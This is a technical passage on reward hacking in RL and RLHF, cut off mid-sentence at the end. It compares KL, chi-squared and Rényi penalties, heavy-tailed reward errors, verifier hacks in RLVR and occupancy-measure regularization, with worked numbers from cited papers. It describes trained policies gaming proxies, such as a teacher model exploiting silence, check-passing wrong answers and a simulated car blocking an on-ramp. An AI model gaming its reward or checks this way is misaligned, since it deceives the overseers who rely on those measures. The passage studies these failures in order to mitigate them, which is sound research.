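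A limit on reverse KL can fail even when the reward's tail doesn't follow a power law. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the chance of a reward above x is exp(−x^θ), with θ below 1. The rule in this example draws n such rewards, picks the highest with probability 1/log n, and otherwise picks one at random. As n grows, the average reward increases without limit, while the KL from a random pick stays below a constant. For θ = ½ and a million draws, the average reward is about 17 and the KL is 0.74 nats. For a trillion draws, the average is about 31 and the KL is only 0.84 nats.

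Always picking the best of n is safer, since no response can then become more than n times as likely as before. Zhang and colleagues prove that its gain grows at most like (log n)^(1/θ). They also propose replacing KL with the Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

(1/(α − 1)) · log E_{y∼π_ref}[u^α],

where u is the density ratio. It approaches KL as α approaches 1, and at α = 2 it is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence. They prove that a fixed Rényi budget caps the reward gain for every tail of the form exp(−x^θ). Their proof doesn't cover power laws such as the Student-t, and the cap doesn't shrink to zero with the budget. In their experiments, which used rewards with artificially thickened tails and attacks on reward models, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the proxy reward closer to the true one than KL did.

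Heavy-tailed reward errors also cause problems without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues consider a policy that samples from the reference model and keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds t. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a much heavier tail, the average true reward of the kept responses approaches the reference model's average as t grows. This happens because the proxy reward is the sum of true reward and error, and when that sum is extremely large, the error almost always accounts for the excess.

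### Thin-tailed, independent errors

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the average true reward of the optimal policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero.

The short proof in their appendix doesn't establish this. It splits the policy's responses at the median proxy reward, so the average true reward is the mean of the two groups' averages. It then replaces the upper group's average with the overall average, which requires responses with higher proxy rewards to have higher true rewards on average. The proof doesn't justify that assumption. Finally, it takes the limit and sets the overall average to infinity, which is what it was meant to prove. The proof never uses independence, and that condition is missing from the theorem as restated in the appendix.

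The theorem does hold for errors and true rewards with tails as thin as a Gaussian's, and independence makes the argument short. The optimal policy's exponential weight, exp(r̂/β), is exp(r/β) · exp(X/β). When r and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of r. The true reward therefore ends up distributed as if the trainer had optimized it directly with the same β. For any level a, its average is then at least

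β log E_{y∼π_ref}[exp(r(y)/β)] ≥ a + β log P_ref(r > a).

As β goes to zero, the last term vanishes, so the average eventually exceeds any level below a, and a can be arbitrarily high. The statement must be modified for exactly exponential tails, which also count as light, because once β falls below the scale of the tail, the penalized objective has no maximum, just as under heavy tails.

Suppose the true reward is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the error is independent and Gaussian with standard deviation 2. At β = 1, the optimal policy raises the true reward by 1 point and the error by 4, at a KL of 2.5 nats. At β = 0.5, both gains double and the KL reaches 10 nats. The true reward accounts for a fifth of the measured gain in both cases, and it never falls as β decreases.

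Dependence between error and quality removes the guarantee even if the tails are thin. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is zero except where the true reward lies between −1 and 1. There the error is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4. The average error is thus zero at every level of quality. But the highest proxy rewards come from large errors inside that band, so the true reward never averages more than 1 however strong the selection. (They print a limit of 0. The limit is 1, because a response near the top of the band needs a smaller error to pass the threshold.)

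Kwa and colleagues suspect that real errors are dependent in some such way. This would explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even though the reward models Kwa's group tested look light-tailed. Kwa's group also allows that OpenAI's reward models might have heavier tails than the open ones.

### What the measurements found

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens that Llama 7B-chat had generated.

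The small model's scores on random tokens looked roughly Gaussian, as did Starling's scores on the Llama responses. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. One outlier suggested a heavy tail, but the Hill estimator, which measures how quickly extreme values become rare, was consistent with a light one. The Llama responses matter more because they come from a chat model, which resembles a real reference model. Zhang and colleagues also say that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. These tests measure the proxy reward, not its error, but a heavy-tailed error would normally make the proxy reward heavy-tailed too.

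Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched adversarially for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best had a reward of 2.2377, and Llama's log-probability of producing it was −1,339.70. A policy that behaves like Llama 99% of the time and outputs this sequence 1% of the time has a KL of about 0.01 × (1,339.70 + log 0.01), or 13.35 nats, as they report.

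The paper gives the reward gain as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), which is 0.0190, but reports 0.02571. Adding the two numbers instead of subtracting gives 0.0257, so perhaps Llama's average reward was −0.3329 and the formula has the wrong sign. Either way, the gain is about 0.02 points, which is tiny for a KL of 13.35 nats. With the same KL, a policy could instead keep only the best one in 630,000 of Llama's own responses.

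This is weak evidence about the errors that matter most. The sequence has a log-probability of about -10 nats per token, so it is close to gibberish. A fluent response that exploits the reward model might have a log-probability only 10 or 20 nats below that of an ordinary response, but the search wouldn't favor it because it maximized reward without regard to probability. Kwa and colleagues say that they can't rule out heavy tails, since nobody can search all of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

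They also say their negative theorem has limited implications for training. The low-KL policies exist, but they are only one family among many high-scoring policies, and training may not find them. In their view, reward and KL are more likely to grow together, which leaves room for real improvement. Light-tailed or bounded rewards rule out catastrophic Goodhart, and a developer can clip an unbounded reward. However, clipping is harmful when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system trained on clipped profits would have no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the clipping limits.

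They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Suppose a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme each exploit is. At a fixed KL, it can make the exploits more extreme if it also makes them rarer or lowers the quality of its ordinary responses. Once the proxy reward is large, lowering quality reduces it much less than making the exploits rarer does.

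### Rare acts under a small budget

Strictly speaking, a response of limited length has finitely many possible values, so its reward can't be heavy-tailed. The practical problem remains, because making a rare act somewhat less rare costs very little KL. Suppose the reference model performs some act once in a million responses, and the policy performs it with probability p while leaving the relative odds of everything else alone. The KL is

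p log(p/0.000001) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/0.999999).

| How often the policy performs the act | KL in nats |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 6.2 |
| Always | 13.8 |

The first row is a ten-thousandfold increase for less than a tenth of a nat. At the 6 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed in their descriptive-text task, the policy could perform the act in 48% of its responses. (Chi-squared, without the ½, is about 100 in the first row.)

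A 1% rate may be acceptable for a factual slip, but it would be a serious failure for a dangerous act. A model that answers a million requests a day would go from about one such act a day to 10,000. Bounding the reward helps little unless the bound is small. If the act earns 1,000 points more than anything else, doing it 1% of the time adds 10 points to the average proxy reward, with a reverse KL of 0.08 nats.

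Sampling from the reference model is also unlikely to reveal the act in advance. The chance of seeing it at least once in 16,000 responses is about 1.6%.

### A reference model that only imitates people

A finite limit on reverse KL rules out any action to which the reference model gives zero probability. This is the main attraction of reverse KL as a safety constraint. But a language model gives some probability to almost everything, including things that the people who wrote its training data would never do. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to a learned imitator is therefore a much weaker constraint than staying close to the people it imitates.

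KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose the trusted people never perform some act, and the reference model performs it with a small probability ε/2 but otherwise matches them. Training the reference model on the people's behavior makes KL(people ‖ reference) small, and here it is less than ε. If the policy is identical to the reference model, KL(policy ‖ reference) is zero. But KL(policy ‖ people) is infinite, because the policy sometimes does what the people never do.

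The main theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian imitator that starts with every computable model of how people might act. A model whose program is L bits long gets an initial weight of 2^(−L), so simpler models get more weight. The imitator updates these weights on the behavior it observes and predicts with the weighted average of the models' predictions. This method is Solomonoff induction, which no real computer can carry out.

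For each model in the mixture, there is a second model that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, then acts to earn nearly the maximum reward. The second model's program is longer by Δ bits, enough to describe the reward, the event and the target reward level, and to include a short search routine. Because the two models agree on everything observed so far, the second keeps at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the first one's weight. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking behavior at least a 2^(−Δ) share of its prediction. A policy that always follows this behavior is at most Δ log 2 nats from the imitator. If Δ is 20 bits, this bound is 13.9 nats, about the same as for always taking an action that the imitator gives a one-in-a-million chance.

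This is worse than an ordinary rare act for two reasons. First, it uses up the KL budget only once, however long the policy goes on acting afterwards. Second, more training data barely helps, because it only makes unprecedented events take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. So if the only ways to earn nearly the maximum reward are harmful, the policy with the highest reward within a budget of Δ log 2 nats is harmful, no matter how well the people behaved. They also show that a total variation limit would fail even if the reference model imitated the people perfectly, so they do not attribute the problem to KL in particular.

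To look for the effect in a real model, they used Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained language model with no fine-tuning, as both the reference model and a simulated student. They trained a policy with reinforcement learning to play the teacher. The reward was a small classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies were. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. A constant KL penalty per token was hard to tune, because the policy either found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty or learned nothing. They instead built a network that can't exceed a given KL for the whole conversation, and tried limits of 10 and 20 nats.

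With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scores an empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The teacher used most of its KL budget on the first few silences, after which the reference model itself predicted more of the same. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fits more replies into the conversation. With a limit of 10 nats, it could not reliably stay silent, but it still used nearly the whole budget on silence. GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged the reference model better than the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time and better than the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time.

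When conversations were longer but the total KL budget stayed the same, silences were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL of a response or conversation instead of the average per token.

The experiment supports only part of the theory, as they acknowledge. It shows that a policy can steer a language model into a simple pattern with a modest one-time increase in KL divergence. It doesn't test an unprecedented event, or show that high-reward behavior is simple in general, since silence would be simple whatever the reward. They guess, without having counted, that a teacher keeps answering with silence in fewer than one in 22,000 (about e^10) training conversations. The theorem also describes a perfect Bayesian learner, and a neural network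 might rule out strange behavior more firmly or less firmly than that. They reply that the ideal learner is very careful and open-minded, so its failure should worry anyone whose models are becoming more careful. The difficulty in the ideal case is that a learner that admits ignorance must leave some probability on behavior it has no evidence against.

They propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model assigns it and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, the true model of the people it imitates is among the plausible ones, so the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. Any policy within a KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the people. However, the system must sometimes stop and ask for help, and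 staying close to people may limit how far it can surpass them. No one knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model, so they could not test it.

Pessimism can also be built into the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares training with and without a KL penalty on two kinds of reward model. With an ordinary reward model, the policy trained with the penalty did much better, so the penalty does contain some reward errors in practice. With a reward model designed not to overrate unfamiliar responses, the policy trained without the penalty did better. Most of the penalty's benefit in these runs therefore seems to have come from compensating for overrated responses, and without overrating it only limited how much the policy improved.

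### Hacking already present in the reference model

An exploit need not be rare under the reference model. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study training on automatic checks, such as whether code passes a set of tests. Each response earns a reward of 1 if the check accepts it and 0 otherwise. They assume the check accepts every correct response, and they define a hack as an incorrect response that the check accepts.

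For a policy at KL divergence K from the reference model, Pinsker's inequality gives

|P_π(hack) − P_ref(hack)| ≤ √(K/2).

The bound limits how far the probability of hacking can move, in either direction, from the reference model's rate. It does not reduce the hacking that the reference model already does. If the reference model hacks in 30% of its responses, a policy with a KL of zero does too. The bound guarantees a low final hacking rate only if both the reference model's rate and the KL are low.

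Moya and colleagues also bound K itself. In idealized training that starts at the reference model and follows the exact gradient of the penalized objective, that objective never falls and the reward can't exceed 1, so K is at most (1 − p)/β, where p is the acceptance rate at the start. With p = 0.5, a β of 10 keeps K to at most 0.05 and the change in hacking below 16 percentage points. A β of 0.1 allows K to reach 5 nats, where the Pinsker bound on that change exceeds 1 and so gives no limit. The Pinsker bound is also loose for rare hacks. At 0.08 nats it allows a rise of 20 points, but an act with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model can reach only about 1%.

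No adjustment of the penalty can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses. Suppose every hack that passes the check were really correct, and every correct response that passes were really a hack. The rewards and the KL would stay the same, so training would make the same updates. An update that reduces hacks in the original case would reduce correct responses in the swapped case. So no method that uses only the check's verdicts can guarantee the right result in both cases.

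In an exact reverse KL optimum, hacks and correct responses would at least keep their relative odds, because they earn the same reward, but real training can do worse. Moya and colleagues fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses to a digit-replacement task. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those digits. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the check accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct.

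If the starting model matched its training mixture, the even odds at the start should have left about half the accepted responses correct. The drift toward hacks comes from shared parameters. An update that favors correct responses over rejected ones can favor hacks even more, and the hacks already present add to the gradient in proportion to their share. Over the three kinds of response, the final policy is about 1.06 nats from the starting mixture, while an even split with the same acceptance rate would be about 0.48 nats away. A KL penalty would therefore have worked against the drift, though these runs don't show how much. They compare training with and without audits, in which someone supplies the true label of some accepted responses and the trainer adjusts its updates to reduce the hacks found. With a quarter of accepted responses audited, 95.2% of responses were correct.

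## The case for a chi-squared limit

The reverse KL cap on reward errors holds only when large errors are exponentially rare. A limit on chi-squared needs a much weaker assumption. Let X be the error in a response's proxy reward, with average m and standard deviation s over the reference model's responses. Under the reference model, the density ratio u averages 1 and X − m averages 0, so

E_π[X] − m = E_{y∼π_ref}[(u(y) − 1)(X(y) − m)] ≤ s · √χ²(π ‖ π_ref).

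The last step applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two factors' root-mean-squares. The root-mean-square of u − 1 is the square root of chi-squared, defined without the factor of ½. The only requirement is that s be finite.

In the three-response example, s is 0.015, because the 15-point error occurs once in a million responses. The reverse KL policy at β = 1 gave 73.6% of its probability to flawed responses. Its chi-squared is about 542,000, which has a square root of about 736, so the cap is 0.015 × 736 = 11.04 points, equal to the actual rise in error. The cap can therefore be exact, but it is useful only if chi-squared is small. A policy that samples only from the best fifth of the reference model's responses has a chi-squared of 4, so its error could rise by at most 0.03 points.

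Limiting chi-squared to C also limits reverse KL to log(1 + C), which is 1.6 nats for C = 4. But a policy can have a tiny KL and an enormous chi-squared, so limiting KL does not limit chi-squared.

### Student-t tails and rare acts

The heavy-tail construction, which makes responses with rewards above a threshold t much more common, shows the extent of this protection. The table uses the same rule as before, which raises the probability of a reward above t to 1/t^0.8. It covers Student-t rewards with 3 degrees of freedom, which have finite variance, and with 1.5, which have a finite mean but infinite variance.

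| Threshold t | Average reward, 3 degrees | Chi-squared, 3 degrees | Average reward, 1.5 degrees | Chi-squared, 1.5 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.8 | 570 | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 9.5 | 360,000 | 18.9 | 1.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 23.8 | 230 million | 47.5 | 0.67 |

With 3 degrees of freedom, KL shrinks toward zero as the average reward grows, but chi-squared grows without bound, so a chi-squared budget rules these policies out. With 1.5 degrees of freedom, chi-squared shrinks too. If the policy instead raises the tail probability to c/t, the average reward settles at 3c for any c while chi-squared falls like 1/√t, so no chi-squared budget caps the reward. A chi-squared budget caps the reward only above 2 degrees of freedom, where the variance is finite.

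Heavier-tailed rewards require a penalty on a higher power of the density ratio u. A limit on the average of u^α bounds the average reward if the reward's tail has a finite moment of order α/(α − 1), so Student-t rewards with 1.5 degrees of freedom require α above 3. A hard cap on u itself requires only that the reward have a finite mean.

The rare-act example shows the same contrast without a heavy tail. Raising a one-in-a-million act to 1% of responses gives a chi-squared of about 100, as does keeping only the best 1% of the reference model's responses. The KL divergence from the reference is 0.08 nats for the first policy and 4.6 nats for the second.

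A chi-squared budget still lets a policy make rare acts much more common. If the reference model performs an act with a small probability q, a policy with budget C can raise that probability to about √(Cq). With C = 4 and q at one in a million, that is 0.2%, or about 2,000 acts a day for a model that answers a million requests a day. Limiting the probability to ten in a million would require a budget below 0.0001. With a budget that small, the policy could change the frequency of a common behavior by at most half a percentage point.

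### A proxy defined by its correlation with the true reward

The cap limits the error but doesn't determine how strong the penalty should be. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a coefficient for the penalty from how well the proxy agrees with the true reward on ordinary behavior. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks their goal across the behavior they have in mind. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. But a car trained to maximize average speed stops on the on-ramp and blocks everyone behind it, so that highway traffic flows freely.

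Their definition uses the standard deviations of the true reward, σ_r, and the proxy, σ_r̂, over the reference model's behavior. The proxy counts as a correlated proxy if its correlation ρ (they write r) with the true reward over that behavior is positive. The definition allows the two rewards to differ by any amount on behavior the reference model rarely produces. It excludes rewards that were never sensible proxies, such as the true reward multiplied by −1. A policy optimized for the proxy is reward hacking if it gets a lower true reward than the reference model.

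The theorem takes two lines to prove. Let Z and Ẑ be the true and proxy rewards after subtracting their reference averages and dividing by their standard deviations. Under the reference model, Ẑ − ρZ has mean 0 and variance 1 + ρ² − 2ρ² = 1 − ρ². The Cauchy–Schwarz cap therefore gives E_π[Ẑ − ρZ] ≤ √((1 − ρ²)χ²), and rearranging gives

E_π[Z] ≥ (1/ρ) · (E_π[Ẑ] − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)).

The left side is the policy's gain in true reward over the reference model, in standard deviations. Multiplying the bracket by σ_r̂ turns it into a training objective: the average proxy reward minus β√χ², with

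β = σ_r̂ √(1 − ρ²).

The reference model has no gain and no penalty, so any policy that beats it on this objective has a higher true reward.

With ρ = 0.9 and chi-squared = 4, the penalty term is √(0.19 × 4), or 0.87. A policy at that distance is guaranteed to improve the true reward if its proxy reward has risen by more than 0.87 standard deviations. For example, if the proxy reward is Gaussian and the policy samples from the fifth of responses with the highest proxy reward, its proxy reward rises by 1.40 standard deviations, and the theorem guarantees a gain of 0.59 standard deviations in true reward. If the two rewards are jointly Gaussian, the actual gain is 1.26.

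Under stronger selection, the bound no longer guarantees a gain. Keeping the best 1% raises the proxy reward by 2.67 standard deviations, but the penalty term grows to 4.34, so the bound is −1.9. The actual gain in the jointly Gaussian case would be 2.4.

### What the bound does not promise

The bound can be negative for a good policy. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where some policy improves both the proxy and true rewards but no policy has a positive bound. For every such correlation, they also construct a case where maximizing the bound gives the best possible true reward. They show that the bound is at most (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ times √χ². This maximum shrinks as the proxy gets worse (lower ρ), despite the 1/ρ in front of the bound. For ρ = 0.9 and chi-squared = 4, it is 1.25.

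The cases where the bound is never positive involve several prompts. With one prompt, suppose the penalty includes the ½ but no square root, and no response reaches the cutoff at zero. The chi-squared optimum then raises the true reward by exactly the covariance of the two rewards divided by β, which is 0.09 in the three-response example at β = 1. So with one prompt, any positive correlation between the rewards makes some improvement possible.

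The policy can change its responses but not the prompts, so the relevant covariance between the proxy and true rewards is the one within each prompt. The correlation pooled over all prompts can be high even when the correlation within each prompt is negative. Suppose that 95% of the variance in both rewards comes from differences between prompts, on which they agree perfectly, and 5% comes from differences between responses to the same prompt, on which they are exactly opposed. The pooled correlation is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, but every change to the policy that raises the proxy reward lowers the true reward.

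The theorem still holds in this case. The proxy reward can rise by at most √0.05, or 0.22, standard deviations per unit of √χ², and the recommended penalty is 0.44 per unit, so the best policy is the reference model itself. But a developer who used half that coefficient or less would do harm. The pooled figure is harder to interpret for reward models trained on comparisons, because comparisons between responses to the same prompt give no information about differences between prompts.

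Setting the recommended coefficient also requires knowing ρ. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the proxy's mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then ρ is at least 1 − ε. But a developer needs true rewards for a sample of the reference model's responses to estimate either ρ or ε.

Estimating ρ from a sample can make the coefficient too small, because the sample may miss rare flawed responses. In the three-response example, the true ρ is 0.9988 and the formula gives a coefficient of 0.015. The optimal policy then produces 99.2% good responses and 0.8% flawed ones. But at any coefficient below 0.014, it produces only flawed responses. The change is abrupt because the penalty uses the square root of chi-squared, which grows only in proportion to the flawed share once that share is large. As with the estimate of σ for the KL cap, a sample of a few thousand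 responses would almost certainly include no flawed ones, so the estimated ρ would be 1 and the coefficient would be zero.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replace the bound with the exact worst case. Among all true rewards with correlation ρ to the proxy, the one that is worst for the policy gives a gain of

ρ E_π[Ẑ] − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − E_π[Ẑ]²).

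We can see this by splitting Z into ρẐ and a part uncorrelated with the proxy. Moving along the proxy uses up E_π[Ẑ]² of the chi-squared, so only the remainder can lower the mean of the uncorrelated part. In the best-fifth example, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.59 to 0.64.

The two bounds are positive for the same policies, those with c > 0 and c² + ρ² > 1, where c is the correlation between the density ratio and the proxy reward under the reference model. The exact version gives larger numbers, but it doesn't certify any additional policy as an improvement.

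### Limits on actions and limits on situations

So far we have treated a response as a single choice. When a system makes many choices in a row, they affect the situations it faces later, and a small change in its actions can lead to very different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore state their theorem for the occupancy measure, which is the share of time a policy spends in each combination of situation and action, with later steps counting for less. The average reward is taken over this distribution, so the same proof works when we compute chi-squared between the two policies' occupancy measures.

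In a simulation of a diabetes patient, the proxy reward counts the cost of insulin, so a policy can score well by giving slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step. Each action looks nearly normal, but the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

They also prove that a limit on the average divergence per action can't guarantee an improvement, whichever f-divergence it uses and however it scales the result. Their construction includes a good situation that an agent can leave permanently for a bad one. Suppose that the reference policy leaves with probability 1% at each step, and that a step 100 steps away counts for about a third as much as the current one. The reference policy then spends about half its time in the bad situation, while a policy that leaves with probability 2% spends about two thirds of its time there. The KL divergence between the two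 policies' choices of whether to leave is 0.004 nats per step. If the horizon is ten times longer and the leaving probabilities are ten times smaller, the KL per step falls to 0.0004 nats, but the time in the bad situation stays the same. If the proxy reward is high in the bad situation, leaving more often increases the total proxy reward. The proxy and true rewards can still be positively correlated overall, because they agree in other situations.

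Part of this failure comes from averaging. The total KL over all steps, with the same discounting, is about 0.13 nats at either horizon, which supports Cohen and colleagues' advice to watch the total.

For single-turn chat, the two kinds of limit are the same. The prompt comes from a fixed distribution and the response is a single action, so the prompt's probability cancels in the density ratio. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for every f-divergence. They also prove that the two limits are the same for KL when each token counts as a separate action, if the KL is summed rather than averaged. This holds because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text.

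They expect the two to differ when language models act over many turns or use tools. How much they differ depends on what counts as a situation. If it is the full transcript, the KL equality still holds when tools return random outputs, because the probabilities of those outputs cancel too. But many transcripts can lead to the same state of the world, such as a deleted database. An occupancy measure over states of the world depends only on how often the agent reaches each state, not on the route it takes. A limit on the total KL of transcripts also limits how far this measure can move from the reference model's, but it penalizes harmless differences in route as well.

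Occupancy measures can't be computed directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a classifier to tell the policy's behavior from the reference policy's. A perfect classifier's raw score would equal the log density ratio, so they use the score to adjust the reward. They call the method occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO). They had to clip the adjustment because training otherwise broke down with numerical errors. Making the clipping limit ten times larger or smaller changed the results little, but any clipping weakens the penalty at the extreme ratios where chi-squared differs most from KL.

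### The experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested four penalties, applying either KL or chi-squared divergence to either action distributions or occupancy measures. Their five settings were the traffic and glucose simulators, a pandemic simulator, a small grid world and RLHF. In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets lockdown levels and the proxy reward leaves out their political cost. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing where every tomato looks watered. They trained with five random seeds for each penalty and coefficient, and report the median true reward at the best coefficient.

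The table shows the results outside language models. Higher scores are better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands. The occupancy columns show the better result from two versions, one that counts situations only and one that counts situations with actions.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | Per-action KL | Per-action chi-squared | Occupancy KL | Occupancy chi-squared | Trained on true reward |
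|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.62 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

(Their summary gives occupancy KL only 7.07 on the tomato grid, but their full list of coefficients includes one that reached 7.62.)

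Occupancy limits did better than per-action limits in all four settings. In glucose control, neither per-action penalty improved on the reference policy, while both occupancy penalties improved on it greatly. The choice between chi-squared and KL mattered much less. Among per-action penalties, KL was slightly ahead in three of the four settings. Among occupancy penalties, chi-squared was far ahead on the tomato grid and slightly ahead in traffic and glucose, while KL was ahead in the pandemic simulator. These results are good evidence for limiting occupancy but weak evidence that chi-squared generally beats KL.

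The language model policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The proxy was a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward.

| Training | True reward, median and standard deviation over seeds |
|---|---|
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| Reference model | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |

Both penalties prevented a collapse of about 7 points. Chi-squared gained 0.57 points over the reference model and KL gained 0.44. The difference of 0.13 is about half the standard deviation across KL's seeds, so we can't conclude from the medians alone that chi-squared is better. Laidlaw and colleagues also picked each coefficient by the true reward it produced, which a developer could not do in practice, though both methods had this advantage.

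The range of good coefficients favors chi-squared more clearly. Chi-squared beat the reference model at five consecutive coefficients, from 0.0008 to 0.08, while KL did at only two, 0.025 and 0.08. Both failed badly when the coefficient was about a third of the best one, with results of 14.05 for chi-squared and 12.73 for KL. The theory doesn't explain these values, because the language model experiments penalized chi-squared itself instead of its square root.

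A second comparison used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the median seed, responses from the chi-squared policy beat those of the reference model 52.83% of the time, compared with 51.50% for the KL policy. The chi-squared seeds ranged from 51.98% to 53.98%, and the KL seeds from 11.93% to 53.75%. The best seeds of the two methods did about equally well, but one KL seed hacked the reward. That is a reason for caution about KL, though one failure in five seeds is limited evidence. If both methods failed a fifth of the time, all five chi-squared seeds would still succeed in about a third of such experiments.

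The failed seed also casts doubt on the larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The KL seeds had a median score of 16.81 and a standard deviation of 0.27, so none can have scored below about 16.0. If both comparisons used the same five runs, the larger reward model scored the failed policy only slightly below the reference model, while GPT-4o-mini preferred the reference model in 88% of comparisons. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out a language model trained directly on the larger reward model, because that reward model could be hacked too.

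### Over-caution and later tests

A useful test for over-caution is whether some penalty coefficient blocks hacks and still allows real improvement. In each of four grid worlds, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, trained a safe reference policy in a version without the exploit, a hacking policy on the observed reward and an ideal policy on the true reward. They then checked whether any coefficient on an occupancy penalty would rank the ideal policy above the other two. The coefficient must be small enough that the ideal policy's extra reward exceeds its penalty for distance from the reference, and large enough that the hacking policy's extra reward does not exceed its own penalty.

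Often no such coefficient existed. In one grid world, collecting a diamond earns 1 point per step and collecting a rock loses 1, but a switch makes the observed reward for rocks +10. No coefficient worked in any of ten seeds with either KL or the square root of chi-squared. Testing four grid worlds with two ways of turning learned values into policies gave eight comparisons. Chi-squared worked in more seeds in two of them, KL worked in more seeds in one, and they tied in five. Over-caution is therefore a problem for both divergences.

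The test is harsher than actual training would be, because Opryshko and colleagues compared three fixed policies and did not train one with the penalty. Training might have found a fourth policy that improves on the reference without reaching the ideal, which is the only kind of improvement the theorem guarantees. Their own method uses no penalty. It predicts how each new experience would change the policy and discards the experience if the agent's current estimate of its return would fall. The method needs some initial data free of hacks, and they tested it only on grid worlds and simulated robots.

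Liu and colleagues object that nobody has a principled way to choose ρ, and that the original ORPO experiments tuned the coefficient with the true reward, which would normally be unknown. They also found that the classifier had received too few updates. ORPO policies still visited situations that the reference policy never reaches, where the density ratio should have been enormous, and training the classifier longer greatly reduced these visits. The guarantee therefore depends on an estimate of the density ratio that is least reliable where the penalty matters most.

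Their own method maximizes the exact worst case. They concede that this could be too cautious if the set of possible true rewards is very broad, and offer a version that considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as commute time and acceleration. That version doesn't help with a language model whose reward is a single score.

They reran ORPO on a language model task, again with a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter stand-in for the true reward. Their method had a better worst-case reward than ORPO, as one would expect since it trains on that reward, and its true reward was competitive. An ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only slightly over the reference model. The baselines they list are ORPO, ORPO with more classifier training and the ensemble, so the experiment doesn't test chi-squared against KL.

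A correlation of 0.4 gave the best worst-case reward in the language model task. At that value, the guarantee is positive only if the density ratio's correlation with the proxy reward exceeds 0.92, which requires a policy very close to the linear chi-squared optimum. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with Rényi penalties give indirect support for penalizing large ratios more heavily, but they used artificial tails and attacks on reward models, so they don't show how large the benefit would be in ordinary training.

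## Forward KL, Jensen-Shannon and alpha-divergences in experiments

Most researchers who tested forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and the alpha-divergences wanted more varied responses or more stable training, not protection against reward errors. Their papers also use divergences for two different purposes, and results for one often don't hold for the other.

### Penalty or misfit

So far the divergence has been a penalty, β D_f(π ‖ π_ref), and each f gives a different optimum. In the other job, someone first writes down a target distribution that already includes the reward, usually

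p(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Training then minimizes D_f(π ‖ p), which measures how badly the policy fits the target. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, study this second job. They point out that every divergence then has the same optimum, p itself, as long as the network can represent p.

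For reverse KL the two jobs coincide, because

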